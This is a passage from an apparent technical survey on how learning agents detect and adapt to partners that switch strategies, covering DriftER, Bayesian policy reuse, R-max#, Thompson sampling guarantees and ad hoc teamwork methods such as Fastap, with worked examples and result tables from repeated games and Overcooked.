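The trade-off between delay and false alarms depends on two settings. A short window produces noisy models that may differ by chance, while a long one delays every comparison. Good values for these settings depend on the game and the partner, which the agent does not know beforehand.

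### Tracking prediction errors: DriftER

*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes DriftER, which checks its model of the partner every round. The agent first learns the model and computes the best policy against it. Then, in each round, it predicts the next state, records whether it was right, and computes a 95% confidence interval for its error rate. The upper end of this interval falls after a correct prediction and rises after a wrong one. If it rises n rounds in a row, the agent concludes that its partner has switched and starts learning again.

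Their theorem assumes that the partner explores or slips with probability at most ε in any round. If n is on the order of log δ/log ε, detection is correct with probability 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, n is 3, because the probability that an unchanged partner slips three times in a row is at most 0.1³. This reasoning limits false alarms but not the delay in detecting a switch.

If a partner's cooperation rate falls from 90% to 60% and the model always predicts cooperation, three errors in a row take about 1,100 rounds to appear before the switch and 24 rounds after it. CUSUM with the same rate of false alarms would detect the switch in about 15 rounds, but it requires the new cooperation rate in advance, and DriftER does not.

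*Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) reports that DriftER outperformed earlier algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues) gives more detailed results from Power TAC, a simulated energy market in which competing brokers buy electricity wholesale and sell it to customers. DriftER bid against a rival for the same scarce energy. The rival first offered a price of 20, which DriftER could beat with 25, 30 or 35. After 100 of the 250 trading periods, the rival raised its offer to 34, which only 35 could beat.

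| Average of ten runs | MDP-CL | DriftER |
|---|---|---|
| Periods needed to detect the switch | 85.0 (±55.0) | 33.2 (±13.6) |
| Correct predictions | 58% | 68% |
| Energy traded | 2.9 (±1.3) | 4.4 (±0.5) |
| Own profit | 261 (±66) | 253 (±39) |
| Rival's profit | 254 (±76) | 229 (±64) |

DriftER detected the switch much sooner and more consistently, but this did not clearly raise its profit. MDP-CL earned slightly more, but with ten runs and such large variation, the gap is weak evidence of a real difference. When the rival's bids varied at random around each price, DriftER again earned slightly less than MDP-CL (256 against 260), though the rival earned 229 against DriftER and 306 against MDP-CL.

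Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out in their survey that both algorithms need the partner's policy to stay fixed while they learn it. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), an agent needed several episodes to estimate how cooperative its partner was, so the partner might switch again before the agent had adjusted. The agent's accuracy fell as the partner switched more often.

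### Detection from actions alone

An agent can skip the learning phase if it already has a list of policies that its partner might use. Everett introduced an early example, the Switching Agent Model, in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning* to handle both gradual learning and sudden shifts. It keeps a running total of how badly the partner's actions fit the assumed policy, and infers a switch when the total passes a threshold. In *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) object that the model suits only partners with deterministic actions. The model also does not specify how the total should decay or which reply the agent should choose next.

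Their own algorithm, OPS-DeMo, fills these gaps. It needs no rewards, only the partner's actions and the states in which the partner took them. For each policy on the list it keeps a running error E. If the policy gives the observed action a probability p, the error for that step is 1 − p. The update is

E ← E + (1 − p) − d

with E kept between zero and the threshold. The decay d is a weighted average, αe_f + (1 − α)e_nf. Here e_f is the average error if the partner follows the policy, and e_nf is the average error if it picks actions uniformly at random. When the error of the assumed policy reaches the threshold, the agent adopts the policy with the smallest error and the reply it has trained for it. (Other methods keep explicit beliefs over such a list.)

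The running-error test works much like CUSUM. For a policy that cooperates 90% of the time, e_f is 0.18 and e_nf is 0.5, so with α = 0.9 the decay is 0.212. Each cooperation lowers the running error by 0.112, and each defection raises it by 0.688. On average, the error falls by 0.032 a round while the partner keeps to the policy and rises by 0.208 a round once the partner cooperates only 60% of the time. A higher α speeds up detection, but it also makes the error fall more slowly while the partner keeps to the policy, so false alarms become more common.

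Unlike CUSUM, the running error cannot detect that a partner has started choosing its usual action more often. Suppose the agent assumes 60% cooperation and the partner starts to cooperate every time. Each cooperation adds an error of 0.4, but the decay subtracts at least 0.48, so the running error stays at zero and the agent does not detect the change.

Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo in a grid world where two predators had to catch two prey at the same time. One predator changed its target every 100 steps, and the other had to go for the remaining prey. OPS-DeMo earned 90.0 points per episode on average, with a standard deviation of 18.8. An agent trained with PPO against the switching partner earned 60.1, with a standard deviation of 53.0, because it sometimes failed to catch both prey in time. OPS-DeMo had an advantage in this comparison because it had both of the partner's policies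 on its list and a trained reply to each. The PPO agent chose its actions from the current state alone, with no record of its partner's past actions.

### Shadowing and drift exploration

All these detectors depend on evidence that the agent's own play may prevent it from seeing. Suppose a partner defects every round. The best response is to defect, so the agent does too. If the partner then switches to tit-for-tat, it keeps defecting because the agent does. The agent's model still predicts every round correctly, so the agent has no evidence of the switch. It keeps getting 1 point a round, although the partner would now cooperate if the agent did, and mutual cooperation would give it 3.

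Researchers call this *shadowing*. Whether it happens depends on which policy the partner adopts. A switch to Pavlov would show at once, because Pavlov cooperates after mutual defection. Shadowing also occurs outside the prisoner's dilemma. In a bargaining game from the 2016 study, a buyer using MDP-CL valued an item at 10 and learned to offer 8, which the seller accepted. The seller then became willing to take 6 from a buyer who waited, but MDP-CL kept offering 8 and the seller kept accepting, so MDP-CL never detected the change.

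Ordinary learners explore less over time so that they can use what they have learned, but with a partner that switches policies, this eventually leaves them unable to detect the change. The only remedy is to keep testing actions that currently look inferior, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call *drift exploration*.

How often an agent should test its partner depends on how often it expects the partner to switch. In the example, an agent loses 1 point each time it cooperates with a partner that always defects, so testing the partner this way every k rounds loses an average of 1/k points per round. If the partner switches to tit-for-tat, the agent takes about k/2 rounds to notice, and in each of those it gets 2 points less than it would from mutual cooperation. If such a switch happens every N rounds, this adds a loss of k/N points per round. The total loss, 1/k + k/N, is smallest when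 k = √N, so an agent that expects a switch every 100 rounds should test by cooperating about once every 10 rounds.

Some tests for a switch are riskier than others. During mutual cooperation, the only test is to defect, and a partner playing GRIM will respond to a single defection by defecting forever. Testing can also cause the partner to switch policies.

### Revisiting old knowledge: R-max#

Random exploration often repeats tests the agent has done recently, whereas R-max# directs the agent to retest what it has not checked for a while. It builds on R-max, an algorithm that assumes each action in each state earns the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it there m times. This assumption leads the agent to try every such state-action pair. After m tries, R-max marks the pair as known and stops updating its model of that pair.

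R-max# extends R-max by resetting any known state-action pair that has gone τ rounds without an update. It erases the pair's counts, restores the optimistic reward and computes a new policy, which encourages the agent to try the pair again. Against the partner that moved from permanent defection to tit-for-tat, cooperation would again look attractive after τ rounds, and the agent would discover that its partner now reciprocated.

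Performance depends heavily on τ, the rechecking interval. In the bargaining game, with a switch at round 100, the buyer earned an average of 2.16 when τ was 100, but 1.10 when it was 20 and 1.66 when it was 160. Plain R-max, which never rechecks, earned 1.79, so rechecking at the wrong interval was worse than not rechecking at all. An agent seldom knows the right interval.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues ran a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In each round, the partner had a small chance of switching among tit-for-tat, Pavlov and permanent defection.

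| Average reward per round | 2% chance of a switch | 1% chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent told of every switch | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| R-max# combined with MDP-CL | 2.05 | 2.09 |
| MDP-CL with random exploration | 1.94 | 2.05 |
| MDP-CL | 1.70 | 1.84 |
| R-max# | 1.69 | 1.73 |

Adding exploration to MDP-CL helped considerably. R-max# did no better than MDP-CL without exploration, because it kept exploring and made too little use of what it had learned. The best agent combined a detector with directed exploration. These scores are optimistic because the researchers gave each algorithm the settings that worked best against this partner.

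Detecting a switch can also be wasted effort. When the partner switched between mixtures of tit-for-tat and Pavlov, plain R-max earned more than every version of R-max#, by up to 0.5 per round. The switch did not change the best response, so R-max# gained nothing from relearning and lost reward while doing it.

### A guarantee for rare, large switches

DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies*, prove how little an agent can lose to a switching partner. They assume that the partner's policy belongs to a known family, such as weighted mixtures of a few standard strategies, and that the agent has to learn the weights. Their algorithm, TSMG, proceeds in *epochs*:

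1. The agent draws one set of weights at random from its current beliefs and computes the best response to it. This method, *Thompson sampling*, explores widely while the agent is uncertain and less as its beliefs narrow.
2. It plays that response for at least L rounds, until the game returns to a chosen starting state, and updates its beliefs after every round.
3. It then compares how often the partner took each action in each state during the last two epochs. For each state it adds up the absolute differences, and it takes the largest total.
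4. If this exceeds a threshold b, the agent resets its beliefs to those it started with.

They measure performance by *regret*, the reward the agent lost compared with a player who knew every policy and every switch in advance. If the partner goes through ℓ phases in T rounds, with a fixed policy in each, the expected regret grows no faster than

ℓ + √(ℓT log(T log T))

No algorithm can guarantee less than the order of √(ℓT), so TSMG is nearly optimal apart from the logarithms. The square root arises as it did in the testing example, where the agent lost 2/√N a round. Over T rounds with ℓ = T/N phases, that adds up to 2√(ℓT).

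Ignoring constants and logarithms, √(ℓT) is about 775 for six phases in 100,000 rounds, while an older method that resets on a fixed timetable has a bound of order ℓ^(1/3)T^(2/3), or about 3,900. TSMG's advantage depends on switches being rare. If the partner switches every 100 rounds however long the game lasts, √(ℓT) is T/10, and the average loss per round never shrinks.

The proof assumes that every switch is large and that each phase lasts at least two epochs and is long enough for the agent to learn the new policy. The threshold b must be larger than the differences that chance produces between epochs and smaller than half the size of the smallest switch. Halving the size of the smallest switch roughly quadruples the required epoch length. The theorem therefore does not cover a partner whose policy drifts slowly as it learns.

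Shadowing is outside it too. The accuracy of the comparison depends on how often the agent visits the rarest state. An agent that always defects never reaches a state in which it has just cooperated, so the bound guarantees nothing.

DiGiovanni and Tewari's experiments went beyond these assumptions. The theorem requires a threshold below 1, because no switch can measure more than 2, but they used 1.5. They also did not check that the game kept returning to a starting state. Even so, in the prisoner's dilemma and a grid world, regret grew roughly with the square root of time and stayed far below the regret of the same algorithm without detection. In a game where the players preferred different ways to coordinate, regret grew almost in proportion to time, though it was still lower than without detection. Epochs lasted 2,500 rounds, so a switch could go unnoticed for up to 5,000 rounds, which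 is acceptable in a game of 100,000 rounds but makes the method useless in a game of 200.

### What regret leaves out

This kind of regret compares the agent with a player who replied perfectly to the sequence of policies the partner actually used. It takes that sequence as given, even though the partner may have chosen those policies because of what the agent did.

Suppose a partner cooperates unconditionally for 50 rounds. If the agent defects more than five times in those rounds, the partner defects for the remaining 950; otherwise it keeps cooperating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always defects earns 50 × 5 + 950 × 1 = 1,200. Defection was the best response to both policies the partner used, so the agent's regret is zero, but it would have earned 3,000 by cooperating throughout.

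DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that their measure is weaker than one that accounts for how a strategic partner would have responded to better play. They chose it because it requires no assumption about why the partner switches. An agent could detect every switch immediately and reply perfectly each time, but still have caused the switch that reduced its reward the most.

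## Recognising which known strategy a partner is using

An agent that detects a switch still has to find out what its partner is doing now. OPS-DeMo does this by picking the strategy on its list with the smallest running error. Most other methods that use such a list derive from Bayesian policy reuse (BPR), which keeps a *belief*, a probability for each strategy on the list.

### How Bayesian policy reuse works

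Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015) designed Bayesian Policy Reuse for a single agent that has only a few attempts at an unfamiliar task. In one of their examples, a robot golfer has four clubs and three shots but cannot judge the distance to the hole. It has practised with every club on four holes of known length. After one shot, it compares the ball's approximate landing position with its experience of those holes to estimate how the other clubs would do, without having to try them.

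Later researchers put partners' strategies in place of tasks. Before the game, the agent then needs:

- a *policy library*, with a good reply to each known strategy
- a *performance model* P(U | τ, π), the probability of each score U when it plays policy π against strategy τ
- an *observation model* P(σ | τ, π), the probability of each signal σ in the same pairing

A *signal* is anything the agent observes that is correlated with how well its policy is doing. It may be the score for a whole episode, a single reward, or the full record of states and actions. The full record carries the most information but takes the most data to model. Preparation takes a lot of work because the agent has to play every policy in the library against every strategy, which means a hundred pairings for ten policies and ten strategies.

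In each episode, or each round of a repeated game, the agent then does three things:

1. It chooses a policy using its belief β and the performance models.
2. It plays that policy and observes the signal σ.
3. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

β′(τ) = P(σ | τ, π)·β(τ) / Σ P(σ | τ′, π)·β(τ′)

where the sum runs over all strategies τ′ on the list.

Suppose the list contains tit-for-tat, Pavlov and *Bully*, which always defects, and each plays the wrong move in 5% of rounds. The agent starts by giving each strategy a probability of 1/3, and it opens by cooperating. If the partner's first move is to defect, the probability of Bully rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.90. If the partner cooperates, the probability of Bully falls to 0.03, and those of tit-for-tat and Pavlov both rise to 0.49. These two remain equal because both strategies open with cooperation.

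An agent that always chooses the policy with the highest expected score may never discover a better one, because that policy may produce the same signal whichever strategy the partner is using. Rosman and colleagues offer several rules that add exploration. The agent can occasionally pick a policy at random, use Thompson sampling, or favour policies that should reduce its uncertainty. Several later versions use a rule called expected improvement. As the paper defines it, the agent picks the policy most likely to beat the best expected score, regardless of the size of the gain, so it would choose a 60% chance of gaining one point over a 40% chance of gaining ten.

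### How certainty delays recognition

Bayes' rule as written assumes that the partner's strategy never changes. Suppose the partner is either a cooperator, which cooperates 90% of the time, or a defector, which cooperates 10% of the time. Each cooperation multiplies the odds in favour of the cooperator by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each defection divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, 20 cooperations raise them to 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹ to 1. If the partner then becomes a defector, the odds are even again only once its defections outnumber its new cooperations by 20, which takes about 25 rounds because it still cooperates 10% of the time.

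Suppose the agent now assumes a 5% chance each round that the partner changes to the other type. After each update, it replaces b, its probability that the partner is the cooperator, with 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b).

| Observation | Belief in the cooperator after the update | Belief carried into the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cooperations | 0.993 | 0.944 |
| First defection | 0.1 × 0.944/(0.1 × 0.944 + 0.9 × 0.056) = 0.65 | 0.637 |
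| Second defection | 0.1 × 0.637/(0.1 × 0.637 + 0.9 × 0.363) = 0.16 | 0.197 |

Two defections are now enough to tip the agent's belief, but a genuine cooperator will sometimes defect twice. The sequence defect, cooperate, defect is also enough, since it lowers the agent's belief that the partner is a cooperator to 0.49. Any two defections by a cooperator within three rounds therefore cause a false alarm, which happens about once every 63 rounds. If the agent instead assumes a 1% chance of change, two defections in a row are still just enough to tip the belief, and false alarms happen about once every 110 rounds.

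These false alarms do little harm, because a single cooperation usually restores the belief. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the agent would hunt hare after one failed stag hunt, since it then expects the partner to join only 61% of the time. With a genuine cooperator, this caution loses about 0.07 points a round. The agent that assumes a fixed type loses nothing until the partner switches to defecting. It then keeps hunting stag for about 25 rounds and loses 2.6 points in each, or 65 in all, while the agent that allows for switches loses about 3 in all.

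In *Learning against sequential opponents in repeated stochastic games*, Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers make a similar adjustment between games, mixing the agent's current belief with its initial one. (The example above is equivalent to a 10% chance of drawing a new partner from an even mix, since half of the new partners would be of the old type.) Their agent assumes that the chance of a change depends on the number of games since the last change. In their test, the partner changed every ten games and they had told the agent to expect this, so its good results are weak evidence of how it would perform when the timing is unknown.

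### BPR+ and switching partners

*Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) adapts BPR to partners that switch strategies. Its algorithm, BPR+, keeps the probability of every strategy above a small minimum, so that none is ever ruled out, but it does not explicitly model the chance of a switch. In the two-type example, a minimum of 1% would cap the odds at 99 to 1, and three defections would be enough to make the other type more likely.

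BPR+ also keeps exploring after it has identified the partner, because shadowing could otherwise hide a switch from Bully to tit-for-tat. It explores more when recent rewards are low, since that is when it would gain most from noticing that the partner has improved.

BPR+ detects a strategy that is not on its list by calculating how probable its recent rewards were under each known strategy and averaging this over the last n rounds. If every strategy's average stays below a threshold ρ for n rounds, BPR+ starts to learn a new model. Like MDP-CL, it explores while the partner keeps to one strategy and then computes the best reply. It also fills in the missing performance models by simulating the old policies against the new strategy and the new policy against the old strategies.

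In tests on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, BPR+ reached the best possible reward in under five rounds when its list included all three strategies and its partner never switched. A priori MDP-CL, a version of MDP-CL that also has the list but explores at random until one model fits perfectly, needed about 15 rounds against Bully and more than 20 against Pavlov. BPR+ sometimes mistook Pavlov for tit-for-tat, but this did no harm while both players cooperated.

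In the next test, the partner switched strategies once, halfway through 100 rounds. The table gives average rewards per round over 100 trials. WoLF-PHC is a variant of Q-learning that adjusts its policy gradually and keeps no list of known strategies.

| Partner's switch | Agent told of the switch | BPR+ | BPR+ without continued exploration | A priori MDP-CL | WoLF-PHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
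| Bully to tit-for-tat | 2.0 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Bully to Pavlov | 2.0 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.47 |
| Pavlov to tit-for-tat | 3.0 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.81 | 2.09 |
| Pavlov to Bully | 2.0 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 1.70 | 1.51 |
| Tit-for-tat to Bully | 2.0 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.65 | 1.34 |
| Tit-for-tat to Pavlov | 3.0 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.81 | 2.08 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

Continued exploration gained 0.68 a round in the first row and lost up to 0.05 in the others. A hostile partner's change to reciprocating is the most important switch to detect for an agent that is meant to cooperate.

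The benefit of a library was clearest when BPR+ started with only tit-for-tat and Pavlov in its library. The partner switched to Bully at round 100, and BPR+ had learned a reply by about round 160. When Bully returned at round 300, BPR+ found the right reply in about three rounds. In a longer test, BPR+ started with an empty library, and the partner picked a strategy at random every 200 rounds for 2,000 rounds. BPR+ averaged 2.17, compared with 2.11 for a priori MDP-CL, 1.77 for WoLF-PHC, and 2.32 for an agent told of every switch. The lead of BPR+ over a priori MDP-CL was statistically significant but small.

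### Partners redrawn every few games

BPR updates its belief once per episode, which is slow if an episode is a long game and the partner soon leaves. *Towards a Fast Detection of Opponents in Repeated Stochastic Games* (Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, 2017) studied an agent that met a randomly drawn partner for five to ten games at a time and was never told who it was. The paper's algorithm, Bayes-Pepper, updates one belief from the final score of each game and another from states and actions during the game, so it can change its response partway through.

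Bayes-Pepper was tested in a grid world with a small prize and a large one. A cooperative partner let the agent reach the large prize, while a defecting one usually blocked the way. Over 150 games, Bayes-Pepper averaged 5.44 points a game. Pepper, a learning algorithm without a list of partners, averaged 2.33, and an agent told who its partner was averaged 8.48. A fairer comparison than Pepper is a single fixed policy that, like Bayes-Pepper, had trained against both partners beforehand. It averaged 3.02. Recognition thus gained about 44% of the difference between that policy and the agent told who its partner was.

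With partners that never changed, Bayes-Pepper came much closer to the fully informed agent, with 11.19 against 12.40 for the cooperative partner and 2.87 against 3.02 for the defecting one, so most of its shortfall came from the changes. When a partner stays for only five to ten games, an agent that needs a game or two to recognise it loses a large share of that time. Some recent work, such as *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), avoids the problem by assuming that the partner's policy stays fixed for the whole episode.

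### Better signals and partners that reason

Rewards can be a poor signal, because two strategies may give the agent the same reward for its current policy, as tit-for-tat and Pavlov do during mutual cooperation. Zheng, Meng and colleagues, in *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents*, combine rewards with a model of the partner's behaviour. Their algorithm, deep BPR+, uses neural networks, so it can handle games with too many states for a table. Signals more informative than rewards usually take many samples to model, but *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (2022) reduces the number of samples by fitting functions that predict the next state.

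Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, tested what happens when the other player also uses Bayesian policy reuse (BPR), and so changes its policy based on what it believes about the agent. Their algorithm, Bayes-ToMoP, keeps the usual belief about the other player's policy and adds a second belief about what that player expects the agent to do. It uses the second belief to predict the other player's next choice, and gives this prediction more weight while the agent's results are improving.

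In a simple soccer game, the win rates were:

| Agent | Against a player using BPR | Against a player switching among fixed policies |
|---|---|---|
| BPR with neural networks | 49.8% | 99.4% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6% | 99.5% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% |

Against the switching player, the extra signal in deep BPR+ made almost no difference, because ordinary BPR already recognised nearly all of that player's strategies. Reasoning about the other player's beliefs, as Bayes-ToMoP does, made a large difference against BPR, but it helps only when an agent reasons one level deeper than its opponent. When two Bayes-ToMoP agents played each other, neither gained an advantage.

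Yang and colleagues tested Bayes-ToMoP only in competitive games, and it evaluates its predictions by whether it wins. The underlying problem also occurs in cooperation. Suppose two partners have to choose the same side of a corridor but start on different sides. If each recognises the other's choice and they both switch at the same time, they will again be on different sides.

### Recognising a cook's current task

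People rarely follow a strategy as simple as tit-for-tat, and a list of whole human strategies would be very long. *Beyond Single Stationary Policies* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) lists subtasks instead. It uses Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and score together by filling pots and serving soup. In most of the paper's kitchens, the subtasks are "place onions in the pot", "deliver soup", "do both" and "others". The agent has a separately trained policy for responding to each.

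The collaborative BPR algorithm keeps a short queue of the partner's latest actions and calculates how likely those actions would be under each subtask. A queue of 20 actions worked best. The agent combines the resulting belief with one from earlier episodes, whose weight shrinks at every step, and can change its policy at any time. Because the published update applies the whole queue at every step, it can count the same action up to 20 times, which can make the belief far too certain.

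In simulations, the partner switched among scripted policies every one or two episodes, or every 100 or 200 steps of a 600-step episode. In most cases collaborative BPR outscored three agents that each had a single policy: one trained with copies of itself, one with imitations of human players, and one with a varied set of partners. This test favoured collaborative BPR, because its library contained replies to the partner's scripts. In a second test, which replaced the scripts with partners at different stages of training, collaborative BPR again outscored the agent trained with varied partners, especially when the partner was unskilled.

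The human test had 25 volunteers, nearly all new to the game, split into four groups that each played in a different kitchen. Collaborative BPR scored significantly higher in nine of twelve comparisons. In one recorded game, the human picked up the soup while the Collaborative BPR agent was holding a dish. The agent put the dish down and started on the next pot, while the agent trained on human imitations kept holding its dish. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because each kitchen had only about six people and the statistical tests were one-sided. The study also compared only scores, so it doesn't show how often people changed subtasks or how often the agent recognised the change.

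*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) provides a more direct test by comparing versions of one agent playing Overcooked with people. In all five kitchens, the two versions that predicted the human's behaviour had higher average scores than the version that did not.

An agent can recognise its partner's strategy correctly and still respond badly. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026), a language model chose skills such as chopping or washing, while a separate Bayesian tracker inferred the partner's current skill. If the partner's actions became unlikely under a confident estimate, the agent interrupted its own skill and planned again. In an open kitchen, it identified the partner's skill correctly 79% of the time, compared with 78% for ProAgent, an older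 language-model agent. But when their estimates were correct, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable skill in 41% of decisions, and the new agent did so in 20%.

In the same kitchen, with partners that preferred plating and washing, the new agent scored 1,533 on average, compared with 1,190 for a version that was given the same belief but could not interrupt itself. But in a ring-shaped kitchen with partners that preferred fetching ingredients, the new agent scored 506, lower than the 607 scored by a version with neither the belief nor the interruptions, though scores there varied widely.

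### Bayesian tit-for-tat

*Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studies a player that copies the strategy it believes its partner is using, instead of looking for the best reply. The game has a rich state, where a cooperator loses 1 and gives the partner 10, and a poor state, where the partner gets only 2. Any defection in the rich state moves the players to the poor one. Four probabilities describe a partner's strategy: its chance of cooperating after the player cooperates and after the player defects, in each state. The Bayesian player first treats all combinations of these probabilities as equally likely. After each round, it finds the most probable combination and uses it as its own strategy.

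Unconditional defectors cannot invade a population of these Bayesian players, who soon defect against them. Unconditional cooperators can invade it, because they always cooperate with one another, while two Bayesian players sometimes defect against each other and so earn less. The beliefs of two Bayesian players never settle, because each is copying a strategy that the other keeps revising.

In simulated populations that began with only defectors, adding Bayesian tit-for-tat considerably raised cooperation under two of three rules for returning to the rich state. Under the third, the gain was large only when the strategy appeared often as a mutant. But Patra and colleagues deliberately left out every rival that returns cooperation in the rich state, including ordinary tit-for-tat. The simulations therefore show that Bayesian tit-for-tat can establish cooperation among selfish rivals, but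 not whether it does so better than ordinary tit-for-tat, the simpler strategy it imitates.

### Partners outside the library

Bayes' rule divides all of the agent's belief among the strategies on its list, even if none of them fits. Suppose a partner cooperates at random 55% of the time, but the list contains only a 90% cooperator and a 10% cooperator, and the agent assumes the partner's type is fixed. In 100 rounds, the agent would typically see 55 cooperations and 45 defections. The ten extra cooperations make the odds 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1, in favour of the 90% type. In the stag hunt, the agent would confidently keep hunting stag and average 2.2 points a round, although hunting hare would give it 3.

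The BPR+ test for unknown strategies would detect this partner, but it can also classify a known partner as unknown. The published settings were a threshold of ρ = 0.8 and a window of n = 7 rounds. If a known partner cooperates 90% of the time, one defection in seven rounds lowers the average probability to (6 × 0.9 + 0.1)/7 = 0.79. The average stays below the threshold until the defection leaves the window seven rounds later, which is long enough to start a new learning phase. These settings suit the deterministic strategies in the experiments, but not partners that make mistakes.

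Wang and colleagues handle the problem with an "others" category, which they represent by a random player. They tested this in one kitchen by pairing the agent with unskilled partners for ten episodes. With three named subtasks and "others", the average score was 669. Without "others", it fell to 40. Increasing the named subtasks from three to seven while keeping "others" raised the score only to 690. With highly skilled partners, removing "others" made little difference (648 against 623).

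Their proof that the agent eventually finds the best reply assumes that the library covers everything the human might do, which they concede is seldom true. It also requires the human to keep to one subtask until the agent's belief has settled. Bayesian tit-for-tat covers infinitely many strategies without a list, but only those that respond solely to the other player's last action. This excludes Pavlov, which also responds to its own last action. Sequence models that infer a partner directly from the history don't need a list either, but they depend on having trained with suitable partners.

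## Partners that change or are swapped during an episode

An agent that expects new partners only between episodes can simply reset its belief about its partner at the start of each one. When the partner changes during an episode, nothing marks the change, and the agent's memory still holds evidence about the old partner. Gathering enough new evidence to outweigh it takes up part of the remaining episode.

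If the partner in the earlier example switches from 90% to 10% cooperation after round 50 of a 100-round episode, an agent that assumes a fixed type will keep believing it is playing with the 90% cooperator until about round 100, when the episode ends. If the agent had reset its belief at round 50, a single defection would have been enough to make it favor the 10% type.

The environment doesn't reset when a partner is swapped during an episode. In a kitchen, the new partner starts with the pot the old one left half-filled, and some mistakes can't be undone before the episode ends.

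Much of the research on this problem belongs to *ad hoc teamwork*, which *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) defines as cooperation with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. Many methods in this field sort partners into types, much as Bayesian policy reuse does, and assume that each partner keeps its type throughout the task.

### Cutting off old evidence

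Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, dropped the assumption that a partner keeps the same type throughout an episode. Their detector, ConvCPD, calculates how likely each of the partner's recent actions was under each type and arranges the results in a grid with one row per type and one column per time step. The high values stay in one row until the partner changes type, then move to another.

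A convolutional neural network, a kind often used to recognise images, detects this break and identifies the old and new types. With six types, its output is either one of 30 possible changes or "no change". When the network detects a change, the agent discards all earlier evidence and rebuilds its belief about the partner's type from the steps since.

Ravula and colleagues tested this on a grid with two predators and six stationary prey. Both predators had to seize the same prey, and neither could let go afterward, so an agent with an outdated belief could seize the wrong prey and fail the whole episode.

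| Steps in the grid | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 20 | 88% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 14 | 53% |
| 10 | 22% |

Short records contain little evidence because the partner's moves were very noisy. Each partner type was nominally 90% likely to take the next step towards its prey, but further randomisation in the published algorithm reduces this to about 59% when all five moves are available. Longer records add delay because the network detects changes at the middle of the record. With 20 steps, it reports a change about ten steps late.

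Even with this delay, the team finished sooner with the 20-step version than with an agent that ignored changes. With the 14-step and 10-step versions, it finished later than with that agent. These shorter versions also slowed the team down when the partner never changed, while the 20-step version did not. One likely reason for the false alarms is that the training data contained equal shares of all the answers, whereas most stretches of actual play contain no change.

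### Fastap

Ravula and colleagues studied sudden changes within an episode in 2019. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues believed they were the first to do so when they wrote *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (2023). Their method, Fastap, added the ability to train several agents at once and to learn the types of partner instead of starting from a list.

They built on the *Dec-POMDP*, or decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. This describes a team that shares one reward but whose members each see only part of the state. Their *open* Dec-POMDP adds a pool of partners that the designer does not control, and a probability distribution 𝒰 over the time between changes. An episode runs as follows:

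1. The environment draws a group of partners from the pool and a waiting time u from 𝒰.
2. At each step everyone acts on their own observations, and u falls by 1.
3. When u reaches zero, a new group replaces the old one, possibly with a different number of members, and the environment draws a new u.

The aim is to find a joint policy for the controlled agents that maximises the expected discounted reward, with each agent using only its own history of observations and actions. The agents receive no signal when the group changes. Their behaviour does not affect the waiting times, so the change is passive.

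During training, Fastap generates one group of partners after another and either adds each group to a cluster of earlier groups that behave similarly or starts a new cluster. The prior for this choice is the *Chinese restaurant process*, in which the k-th group joins an existing cluster of n groups with probability n/(k − 1 + α) and starts a new cluster with probability α/(k − 1 + α).

Suppose the first seven groups have formed clusters of four and three, and α is 1. The eighth group then has a prior probability of 4/8 of joining the first cluster, 3/8 of joining the second and 1/8 of starting its own. Fastap multiplies each probability by how well that cluster predicts the group's actions. A new cluster becomes more likely than the larger old one only if it predicts the actions more than four times as well. Over 20 actions, that requires an average advantage of only about 7% per action,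 so with long records the behaviour matters much more than the prior. When Zhang and colleagues paired groups from different clusters, they scored poorly, which suggests that the clusters captured real differences.

The agents also have to work out which cluster they are facing. A recurrent network reads the whole team's states and actions and summarises them at each step t as a vector zₜ. Its training minimises

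Σₘ E‖zₜᵐ − z̄ᵐ‖² − log det R, with Rᵢⱼ = exp(−κ‖z̄ⁱ − z̄ʲ‖²)

where z̄ᵐ is the average vector for cluster m and κ is a positive constant. The first term makes the vector settle quickly near its cluster's average and stay there. The second keeps the averages apart. With two clusters, det R is 1 − R₁₂², which is close to 1 if the averages are far apart and falls to 0 if they coincide, making the loss infinite.

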